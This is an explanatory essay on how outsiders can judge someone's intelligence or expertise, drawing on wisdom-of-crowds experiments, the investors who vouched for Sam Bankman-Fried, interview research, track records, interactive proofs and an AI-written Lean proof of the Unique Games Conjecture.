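Songs have no correct answer, so this experiment can't show whether influence makes people less accurate. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) used factual questions instead, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006 (the answer is 198). The researchers put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the others' answers to some questions, either as an average or in full, but not to the rest.

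When the students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the groups did not become significantly more accurate. The correct answer also ended up closer to the edge of each group's range, so an outsider who looked at the middle of the range would be more likely to miss it. The students still became more confident, apparently because they took agreement as a sign of being right, although they had produced much of it by adjusting to one another.

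Influence can also help. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (2022), Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total. Influence tended to help when a few people's first guesses were wildly too high. This pattern was also common in Zurich, where the average first guess for the number of murders was 838 but the middle guess was only 170. In such cases, giving some individuals more weight can keep a few absurd answers from dominating the average. Equal weighting worked better when the first guesses were more evenly spread.

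Judging intelligence is less subjective than judging a song but more subjective than estimating a murder statistic. People can take a test, which gives something like a correct answer, but someone who praises a stranger at dinner hardly ever sees the score. A mistaken reputation can therefore last for decades, whereas the Zurich students learned the truth after their fifth answer.

A reputation can also produce new evidence for itself. A researcher whom everyone calls brilliant will attract better students and more money, and their results will look like further proof, whereas a song doesn't improve when more people download it. But people who discuss someone's intelligence can give reasons, which visitors to the music site couldn't do. Neither experiment measured opinions about people, so we can't say how strong the effect would be at a dinner. People do follow early opinions when they work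 in groups, though. Anderson and Kilduff's teams usually accepted the first answer anyone called out.

### Who vouched for Sam Bankman-Fried

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and within three years investors valued it at $32 billion. In November 2022 its customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them. Billions of dollars of their deposits had gone to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's own trading firm. A New York jury convicted him of fraud the following year, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

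Seven weeks before FTX collapsed, Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that had invested in it, published a long and admiring profile of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. *Sam Bankman-Fried Has a Savior Complex* (Fisher, 2022) recorded who had been impressed by him, and why, before anyone had a reason to revise their memories.

The strongest early evidence came from Jane Street, a trading firm that recruits top mathematics and physics students. Bankman-Fried interned there while studying physics at MIT, and was one of the few interns the firm invited back for a permanent job. Colleagues came to watch him trade. They could see his results, so they were well placed to judge his trading ability.

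Bankman-Fried's next supporters came mostly from effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. William MacAskill, one of its founders, had suggested the internship at Jane Street and later offered him a job at a charity. When Bankman-Fried started Alameda in 2017, he sought a $50 million loan from people in the movement, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided a large part of it. The first 15 employees were also effective altruists. One of them, Nishad Singh, left Facebook after a single conversation with him.

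Singh told Fisher that at the start all the employees and funding came from the movement. Some of these people knew Bankman-Fried well. Caroline Ellison, for example, had worked with him at Jane Street. But people in a close community hear about one another from the same friends, so the opinions of twenty supporters from it are weaker evidence than twenty independent opinions. Many of these supporters also stood to gain from his success, because he gave large sums to the movement's charities.

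Later, Michelle Bailhe, an investor at Sequoia, spent months studying cryptocurrency exchanges and met every founder who would see her. She was impressed that Bankman-Fried had been a top trader at Jane Street, a top firm, so she was relying partly on Jane Street's judgement. Both his parents were lawyers, which also reassured her that FTX would follow the law. When she learned in the summer of 2021 that FTX was raising money, she told her partners to cancel their afternoon for a video call with him.

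On the call, Bankman-Fried answered questions in complete paragraphs. At the end a partner asked about his long-term vision, and he described an app in which people could do anything with their money, including buy a banana. The partners' chat window filled with messages such as "I LOVE THIS FOUNDER" and "I am a 10 out of 10". The partners could read one another's messages, so the first may have influenced the later ones, as earlier downloads influenced later ones in the music experiment. They were also reacting to an ambition, which is one of the hardest things to check.

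An FTX employee watching over Bankman-Fried's shoulder saw that he was playing a video game throughout the call. In the profile, this is a sign of extraordinary ability, but it could equally have meant that he had given the same answers many times before, or that he didn't take the investors' questions very seriously.

FTX raised a billion dollars in that round, and soon afterwards another $420.69 million from 69 investors, who chose the amount as a joke. The number of investors was impressive, but the later ones could all see that famous firms had already invested. The press praised Bankman-Fried too. The Generalist (2021), a newsletter for investors, wrote that he seemed to have "something of a knack" for interpreting risk. It has kept the article online with a note that it came out fifteen months before the collapse.

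Fisher spent a week at FTX's offices in the Bahamas and came away convinced too. He admitted he couldn't say how he knew, but thought decades of interviewing founders had trained his instincts. When Bankman-Fried told him that hardly any book is worth reading, Fisher, who had written three, wondered whether this was a foolish opinion or a clever tease. He gave up trying to work it out, because he assumed that Bankman-Fried, being "obviously a genius", would always be thinking one step further ahead. Fisher had accepted Bankman-Fried's reputation, so he could no longer treat even a silly remark as evidence against it.

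### What nobody had checked

Bankman-Fried's admirers had seen him trade, talk and raise money. Investors and customers also needed to know whether FTX was keeping deposits safe and who could move them, and years of praise for his trading were no evidence about either.

PYMNTS's *Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX and the Demise of the Cool Kids*, a scathing commentary on the Sequoia profile, points out that FTX had no independent board and no chief financial officer when Bankman-Fried made his pitch. An investor would normally ask them about the accounts, and it takes no special intelligence to notice that a company has neither. PYMNTS suggests that investors may have been too embarrassed to ask hard questions about a technology that everyone else seemed to understand.

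Sequoia may have made other checks that a flattering profile would leave out. Better checks might also have failed, because the jury found that Bankman-Fried had conspired to deceive FTX's investors as well as its customers. But an investor who insisted on a proper board and finance chief before investing would have had someone besides the founder to ask. It was too late for that by November 2022, when the business newsletter Newcomer reported that FTX was apparently imploding.

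Bankman-Fried was probably very intelligent. His physics degree from MIT is good evidence, and so is his permanent job at a firm that could measure his profits. In 2017 he noticed that bitcoin cost much more in Japan and South Korea than in the United States, and he found a way to profit from the difference in Japan even though banking rules made it very hard. The collapse doesn't undo this evidence, since highly intelligent people can commit fraud and take reckless risks. The people who called him brilliant may have been right about his intelligence.

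They mistakenly treated his intelligence as a reason to trust him with money. Suppose 95% of founders are honest, whether brilliant or ordinary. Learning that a founder is brilliant then leaves the chance that they are honest at 95%, however many people confirm their brilliance. Brilliance may even increase the damage a dishonest founder does, because a clever fraud is harder to detect and can attract more money.

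A more useful clue in the profile was Bankman-Fried's statement that he was "risk-neutral", meaning that he cared only about the average result of a bet. He would be as happy with a 50% chance of $100 as with a certain $50. Fisher explained approvingly that Bankman-Fried wanted a career in which he was "a coin toss away from going totally bust". To someone who thinks this way, staking everything on a fair coin toss that doubles the money is no worse than keeping it. A person could admire the mathematics and still not want to leave their savings with him, because after ten such tosses in a row the chance of having lost everything is 1,023 in 1,024.

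Fisher drew the opposite conclusion. He wrote that he would trust Bankman-Fried with his money over the other people in the industry, largely because Bankman-Fried seemed so selfless.

### How to ask

None of this means that people should ignore one another's opinions. They can learn more from them by asking in a different way.

It is best to ask people separately, before they have talked to each other or heard your opinion. An employer with three interviewers can have each write down a rating before they meet to discuss the candidate. They can still change their minds later, but the employer will know whether they agreed from the beginning or only after the most senior person spoke. It also helps to see the individual opinions instead of just a summary. In the experiments in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, people followed an average of others'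 estimates much more than the same estimates shown one by one. An average rating of 4 out of 5 looks conclusive, but the separate ratings may show that half the judges had serious doubts.

The listener should also ask what each friend saw for themselves. A friend who says "Everyone at the university says so" is only passing on a reputation, so the listener should ask who there has worked with the stranger. If the friend says "I'd been stuck on a problem for a month, and the stranger solved it while we were talking", that is an observation, and the listener can ask what the problem was. Many chains of praise lead back to one or two people who saw something themselves. In Bankman-Fried's case, several led back to Jane Street, where traders had seen plenty of evidence of his ability, but only in trading.

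Asking a few well-chosen people is usually enough. *How and When to Listen to the Crowd*, an analysis of people's forecasts, found that the first few extra opinions brought the largest improvement. According to the same paper, averaging with friends may work less well than with people picked at random, because friends are more likely to have the same information. Someone who gave up on the stranger's talks after a month may be more useful than another admirer who still attends.

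It helps most to find someone who can check what the stranger says. If one person has an accuracy of .5, the listener will do better by trusting that person alone than by averaging the ratings of any number of friends whose accuracy is .3 and whose ratings correlate .4, since the average's accuracy cannot exceed .47. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) finds that the choice between a crowd and a skilled individual depends on how biased the crowd's members are and how much their judgements overlap. The listener still has to identify the skilled individual, which is the novice's problem again, but it is often easier to find out whether someone has published research on consciousness than whether a stranger is a genius.

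The question also needs to be specific. A neuroscientist can say whether the theory contradicts known facts about the brain, but may have no idea whether its author would make a good business partner. A former colleague may know that but be unable to judge the theory.

Suppose the listener now calls the two friends. The first, a neuroscientist, asked the stranger how the theory explains anaesthesia and got an answer that was new to them and made sense. The second has no background in the subject, but enjoyed the talk and noticed how impressed the neuroscientist was. Only the neuroscientist's opinion is useful to the listener, and it covers only the theory's answer about anaesthesia.

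## Questions, tasks and results that can be checked

The neuroscientist learned more about the stranger's theory from one question about anaesthesia than the other friend did from the whole talk. People who know no neuroscience can also set tests, as long as they can recognize a good result that they couldn't produce themselves. These tests can take anywhere from a single conversation to years of results.

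### Interviews

The easiest test to give is an interview. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind and may ask each candidate something different. Employers and universities often choose people this way, although it works badly. In 1979 Texas lawmakers made a medical school in Houston admit 50 more applicants, whom it had rejected largely because of such interviews. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) cites a follow-up which found that these students did as well as those the school had first accepted.

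Dana and colleagues then ran their own experiment at Carnegie Mellon University. Seventy-six students each interviewed a fellow student for 20 minutes and predicted that student's average grade for one semester. They also knew the student's earlier average, which the researchers told them was the best statistical predictor. Most of them then made the same prediction for a second student they had not interviewed. Predictions correlated .61 with actual grades for the students who were not interviewed, but only .31 for those who were. Using the earlier average alone as the prediction would have given a correlation of .65.

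Some of the interviewers could ask only questions with two possible answers. Halfway through, the student they were interviewing secretly began to answer based on the first letters of the last two words of each question. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, the student said yes, and otherwise no. The student would answer yes to "Do you like exams?" and no to "Do you study every night?", whether or not those answers were true. The interviews carried on normally, and these interviewers were just as likely as the others to say they had learned something useful.

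In a second study, 64 students watched recorded interviews, half of which had random answers throughout. The researchers then told the students this and asked which kind they had seen. Of the 32 who had watched random answers, 19 thought the answers were genuine.

Dana and colleagues suggest that interviewers can fit almost any answer into a story about the candidate, and that irrelevant details distract them from better evidence. They describe a candidate who arrived 25 minutes late but thought she was early because she had the wrong starting time. The panel admired how composed she was despite being late.

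The evidence that interviews make predictions worse is fairly thin. The first study used only seven semester averages from five students, and in the second, watching an interview made predictions neither better nor worse. The evidence that people find sense in random answers is stronger, because both studies found this effect. When the researchers described the methods to 169 other students, 57% thought an interview with random answers would help them more than no interview.

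Structured interviews work better. The interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and scores the answers against standards set in advance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, combined earlier research on how well different methods predict job performance. Their follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), compares their estimates with the most widely cited older ones. In about nine out of ten settings, the correlation between a method's scores and job performance should be higher than the figure in the last column below.

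| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Test of job knowledge | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| Test of general mental ability | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |

The older estimates were too high because researchers had corrected them too much. Correlations look weaker among people who differ little, like the students on the speed dates or staff hired for their high test scores, so researchers raised their figures to compensate. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees, whom companies had usually chosen in other ways, so most of the figures needed little or no correction.

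On the new estimates, an employer using a structured interview would identify the better of two applicants about 64 times in 100, compared with 56 using an unstructured one. Tests that sample the work itself and questions about similar past work tend to do better than measures of general traits. Employers can also combine methods.

The figure for ability tests is low because intelligence accounts for only part of how well people do their jobs, not because the tests measure intelligence badly. That part may be smaller than the table suggests. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which used only studies from this century, covering 40,740 people, estimated the correlation between ability and job performance at .22. An employer who wants a good programmer should therefore give applicants some programming to do. Someone who only wants to know how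 intelligent a person is would do best with an intelligence test, if the person agreed to take one.

Candidates can game all of these methods. They can rehearse common interview questions, memorize facts for a knowledge test or get help with a work sample. Inquirer's *Study shows pitfalls of using AI to cheat in job interview exams* describes an experiment by the website Interviewing.io in which candidates fooled interviewers by secretly using ChatGPT to answer coding questions. An interviewer can make cheating harder by meeting the candidate in person and changing a requirement halfway through the task. UGA's *Interviewing with AI?* reports that job seekers are more likely to exaggerate when software grades their recorded answers.

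Even without a formal interview, the listener at dinner can ask the stranger the same two or three questions they ask every supposedly brilliant person, on a subject the listener knows well. After a few years, the listener will have a set of answers to compare.

### Learning something from the target

Another easy test is to count how often someone teaches you something that you can then verify. The result doesn't depend on the person's manner, and a bluffer will fail as soon as you look up the facts.

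Whether a stranger can tell a listener something new is a test of knowledge rather than intelligence. If the stranger mentions that an octopus has three hearts, the listener can confirm it in a minute, but this shows only that the stranger once read about octopuses. Some eight-year-olds are more intelligent than their teachers and still learn something from them nearly every day.

Defenders of the test could say that the teacher is smarter than the child about that subject at that time, but they would only mean that the teacher knows more. Their case is stronger when someone keeps teaching you things for years and you never catch up. Such people may well learn faster than you, but only if they have had no more time and opportunity than you have. Suppose a woman of 50 knows twice as much history as a man of 20, and both started reading it at ten. She has had four times as long, so on average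 she has learned half as fast.

A lesson is evidence of intelligence only if a brilliant person would be more likely to give it than an ordinary person with the same background. Most doctors could teach most listeners ten things about medicine in an hour, so the tenth adds almost nothing to the judge's estimate of a particular doctor's intelligence.

The test works better when both people are equally new to the task. They could learn an unfamiliar board game together and see who is explaining the strategy after half an hour. The judge could also bring a problem of their own. Someone who has spent a week looking for an error in a spreadsheet knows how hard it is to find, and can confirm at once that another person has found it. An accountant may have seen the same error many times, so it helps to ask about experience before crediting intelligence.

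People can game this test by steering the conversation towards surprising facts they have prepared, so lessons on a subject the judge chose should count for more.

### Track records

A judge who can't assess someone's reasoning can often wait and see whether the person turns out to be right. Goldman, who proposed track records as a novice's best evidence, explains why this is possible. He calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if anyone can. The same statement can be esoteric at one time and exoteric at another. Most people can't work out today whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

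Repairs can be checked in the same way. The owner of a broken air conditioner can't say what is wrong with it, but can feel the cold air after a mechanic has fixed it. Judging a treatment for an illness requires comparing treated patients with untreated ones, because many patients get better anyway. Goldman adds that luck is unlikely to explain a success when there are very many possible answers, as when a doctor picks one drug out of tens of thousands.

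Luck matters much more when there are few possible answers and many people are guessing. Suppose 1,000 people try to predict ten coin flips. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average about one of them will. That person's record looks extraordinary, but they will probably get only about five of the next ten right.

Now suppose that one of the 1,000 can predict each flip correctly 90% of the time. This person has about a 35% chance of a perfect score, while the other 999 will produce about one perfect score between them by luck. Someone who gets all ten right has only about a 26% chance of being the skilled predictor. If the same person gets the next ten right as well, the chance rises to more than 99%. The second ten are much stronger evidence because the judge singled the person out before those flips.

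A commenter on *Evaluating expertise*, an essay on choosing experts, argues that if millions of people play the stock market and 29 get rich, the millions matter as much as the 29 when judging whether those 29 have any skill.

A swindler can fake a perfect record of predictions. Suppose he writes to 1,024 people, telling half that a share will rise this week and half that it will fall. The next week he writes only to the 512 who received the correct forecast, and splits them the same way. After ten weeks, one person has received ten correct forecasts in a row and doesn't know about the other 1,023 people. Honest people do something similar when they remember their successes and forget the rest. A judge should ask to see all of someone's predictions, written down before the results were known.

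The predictions also need to be precise and reasonably difficult. Someone who says every day that tomorrow's weather will be like today's will often be right, so a forecaster should have to beat simple rules like that. *Evaluating experts on expertise* suggests asking an expert for a set of yes-or-no predictions and an estimate of how many will be correct. An expert who expects to get 90% right and gets 60% is overconfident, even if 60% is a respectable score.

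The best-known evidence that some people forecast well through skill comes from tournaments sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of people estimated the chances of events such as the United Nations General Assembly recognizing a Palestinian state by a certain date. Each year the organizers named the top 2% "superforecasters". Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) report in *How generalizable is good judgment?* that the superforecasters became more accurate the next year. If they had only been lucky, they should have fallen back towards the average.

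The organizers had also put the superforecasters on teams together, which probably helped them. The superforecasters were more intelligent than the average forecaster, but they were also more open-minded and more motivated, and they updated their predictions more often. A good forecasting record is therefore evidence of intelligence, but hard work may explain part of the record.

### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

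Some problems have answers that anyone can check immediately, so a judge doesn't have to wait for future events. One example is finding the two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051. Someone who tries dividing by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each larger prime will fail 22 times before reaching 83. Anyone who is given the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication.

There is a quick way to factor 8,051. The number equals 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which is (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. A judge who would never have thought of this method can still confirm the answer by multiplying 83 by 97.

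The gap between solving and checking grows quickly as problems get larger. Finding two ten-digit primes from their product takes more than 50 million divisions if the solver tries each prime in turn, but checking the answer takes only one long multiplication. Sudoku puzzles, crosswords and computer programs that have to produce a known result are also usually easier to check than to solve or write.

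The judge has to choose the problem, because a person who offers to factor a number of their own may have made it by multiplying two primes. Ordinary computers can factor a 20-digit number almost instantly, so the test shows little if the person could be secretly using a phone. A correct answer also doesn't reveal how the person found it. Asked to factor 8,051, someone who tried the first 23 primes and someone who noticed that it equals 90² − 7² would both answer 83 × 97.

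### Questioning someone far more able

A judge may be able to test a claim by asking questions, even when no short answer would settle it. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A prover, who may be vastly more able than the checker, tries to convince the checker by answering random questions that the prover can't foresee.

A blind tasting uses the same idea to check an ability that you don't have. Suppose a friend says that two wines taste different, but you can't tell them apart. You toss a coin out of sight to decide which wine to pour, then ask your friend which it is. If your friend is guessing, they will be right half the time, so they have a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten right in a row and about a one in a million chance of getting twenty.

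The method also works for comparing networks. Suppose a prover has two railway maps, each with 100 stations, and claims that no renaming of the stations would turn one network into the other. The checker can't try every renaming, because there are more of them than atoms in the visible universe, so the checker secretly picks one of the maps, redraws it with the station names shuffled and asks which map it came from. A sufficiently able prover can always tell if the networks are different, but can only guess if they are the same, because the redrawn map could then have come from either.

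By 1990 computer scientists had proved that a checker can use this kind of questioning to verify a huge range of calculations it could never carry out itself. The method works because a prover who makes a false claim has to make further false claims, until one is simple enough for the checker to test.

Suppose the prover says that the formula 2*x* + *y* + 3*xy* adds up to 9 over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The checker could add up four cases, but with 30 variables there would be more than a billion. So the checker asks for the sum over *y* alone, and the prover answers 7*x* + 1. This formula gives 1 when *x* is 0 and 8 when *x* is 1, and these add up to 9, as claimed.

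The checker now picks a random value for *x*, say 5, which makes 7*x* + 1 equal to 36, and asks the prover to justify that number. The prover says that when *x* is 5 the formula becomes 16*y* + 10. This gives 10 when *y* is 0 and 26 when *y* is 1, which add up to 36. Finally the checker picks a random value for *y*, say 4, and the prover's expression gives 74, as does the original formula when *x* is 5 and *y* is 4.

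A prover who had claimed a total of 10 would have needed a false expression in the first step, such as 8*x* + 1, which agrees with the true one only when *x* is 0. If the checker picked any other *x*, the prover would have another false number to defend, and the last one would have to match a formula that the checker can work out alone. With 30 variables, the checker asks 30 questions of this kind instead of adding up a billion numbers.

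With these methods, a weak judge can sometimes test a much stronger prover very reliably. But the claim must be precise, and the prover must not be able to predict the judge's choices. The methods also test whether the claim is true rather than how smart the prover is, since the prover may have had help.

A rougher test could check whether someone understands an obscure theory. The tester takes twenty sentences from a book about the theory, tosses a coin for each one, and swaps two of its nouns if the coin lands heads. An admirer of the theory then tries to identify the original sentences. Someone who understands the book should do much better than chance, but so might someone who has memorized it or who notices that a swapped sentence reads awkwardly.

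### A proof that nobody had understood

Mathematicians have traditionally checked proofs by understanding them. Fortune (2026) reports that a great proof can run to hundreds of pages and take months of explaining before experts trust it. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told the magazine that understanding a result means making it "fit in your brain" well enough to rebuild it from the idea.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture, roughly, as the claim that a certain problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough.

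The proof came with a version in the proof-checking language Lean, but Aaronson wrote the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently nobody understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had been working towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from AI. She complained that it cited irrelevant work and named earlier results without explaining why they applied. The central construction, which she called "some alien craziness", was new to her.

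Many of these complaints would also fit a crank's paper, and a reader judging by style would probably have rejected this one. But Lean had accepted every step, so the formal version of the conjecture is proved, even if no one can follow the ideas. Moshkovitz, who had never doubted that the conjecture was true, expected to learn a lot from the proof.

Other results in the same release had no such guarantee. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the results without Lean versions "could have issues". Huxiu's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, then withdrew three the next day because of sign errors and corrected another 14.

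Even with Lean, a person has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, which examines an earlier OpenAI release, explains that Lean guarantees only that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. If the conjecture in the paper's title was mistranslated into Lean, no error message appears, and the theorem proved is true but "off target".

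Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, so it calculates 3 − 5 as 0 when both are natural numbers. Someone who forgets this while translating a conjecture may end up with a statement that is much easier to prove. Software can search the files for gaps and extra assumptions, but it can't check whether the statement matches what the mathematician meant. Checking that is usually far less work than understanding the proof, but it takes someone who knows both Lean and the subject.

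Lean also can't measure how impressive a proof is. An outsider can get some idea of that by looking at who had tried before. Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the conjecture, had spent seven years on related problems. When he heard rumours of OpenAI's proof in September, he and two students rushed out a 95-page paper on a weaker result, the 4-to-1 Games Conjecture. An outsider who couldn't follow either paper could still see that specialists had failed to settle the full conjecture for 24 years.

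### Chains of comparison

The outsider in that example relies on a chain of comparisons. The specialists are far better at the subject than the outsider, and whoever solved the problem did something the specialists could not. Longer chains can rank people who are all far more capable than any one judge.

Suppose you can solve problem A but not problem B. Only one in ten people who can solve A can also solve B, and only one in ten of those can solve C. So only about one in 100 people who can solve A can also solve C. You don't need to understand C to identify them, as long as someone can confirm who solved it.

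Mathematics competitions use chains like this. The winners of school rounds go on to national rounds, and the best national competitors go on to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Chess ratings link players who have never met through opponents they have in common.

Goldman points out that once a novice has used track records to confirm that a few people are experts, the novice can ask them about others. The novice can also reasonably expect people trained by those experts to be competent, although some experts teach better than others and some have stricter standards.

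Each link adds a chance of error. If five people in a chain each have a 90% chance of being right about the next person, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all five are right is 59%. *Evaluating expertise* compares this to the game of telephone, in which a message changes as people whisper it along a line. The chain also has to end with somebody whose record or reasoning you can examine.

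Results make better links in a chain of comparisons than opinions do, because anyone can count them. But even a perfect chain ranks people only on what it compares. A series of mathematics competitions may identify the best young problem-solver in the country, but that person may have practised for thousands of hours and may have no unusual talent for running a company. The ranking can also depend on which problems are set. If one person is better at algebra and another at geometry, there may be no fact about which of them is the better mathematician.

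### Slow, ambiguous and rare results

All these tests need results that someone can recognize as good or bad, and many fields have few such results. *Evaluating experts on expertise* suggests checking several things about a field before looking for experts in it, including whether the subject is stable enough for old lessons to apply, how soon people can see the outcome of a decision, and whether there is a clear standard for success.

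Experts tend to predict better when they get regular, clear feedback and many chances to learn from it. Mellers and colleagues give weather forecasters, professional bridge players and racetrack bookmakers as examples of people who judge their own chances well. They also cite studies in which parole officers, court judges, investment managers and politicians made inaccurate predictions.

Feedback can be poor even when a field collects plenty of data. A commenter on *Evaluating expertise* who works in teacher coaching writes that data on teachers' performance are nearly always noisy, irrelevant or biased, and that the Gates Foundation spent $100 million trying to solve this problem and found it very difficult. The commenter adds that even golf instructors can't tell which of them improve their students the most.

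Infrequent results make skill hard to judge, even when everyone agrees on what counts as success. Suppose one company founder in ten is highly skilled and succeeds with 40% of their companies, while the others succeed with 20%. A founder who has started three companies, two of them successful, has about a 25% chance of being highly skilled. If each company takes five years, the judge has waited fifteen years and the founder is still probably not highly skilled.

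When nobody can find out the right answer, a judge can still check whether an expert is consistent. Mellers and colleagues describe a study in which 27 general practitioners estimated the chance of heart failure for 45 descriptions of patients, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates for the same patient differed by no more than ten percentage points in 62% of cases, but by more than twenty in 13%. When a doctor's two estimates differ that much, at least one must be wrong. But consistent estimates can also be wrong, and consistency is easier to fake than accuracy, because anyone can be perfectly consistent by giving every patient the same number.

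The stranger's theory of consciousness is especially hard to test, because nobody can observe another person's awareness directly. It might still have some testable consequences. If it implies that a certain pattern of brain activity disappears whenever patients lose awareness, anaesthetists could check whether the pattern disappears when patients stop responding, which is a rough sign that they are no longer aware. That result would support the theory, though several rival theories might have predicted the same thing.
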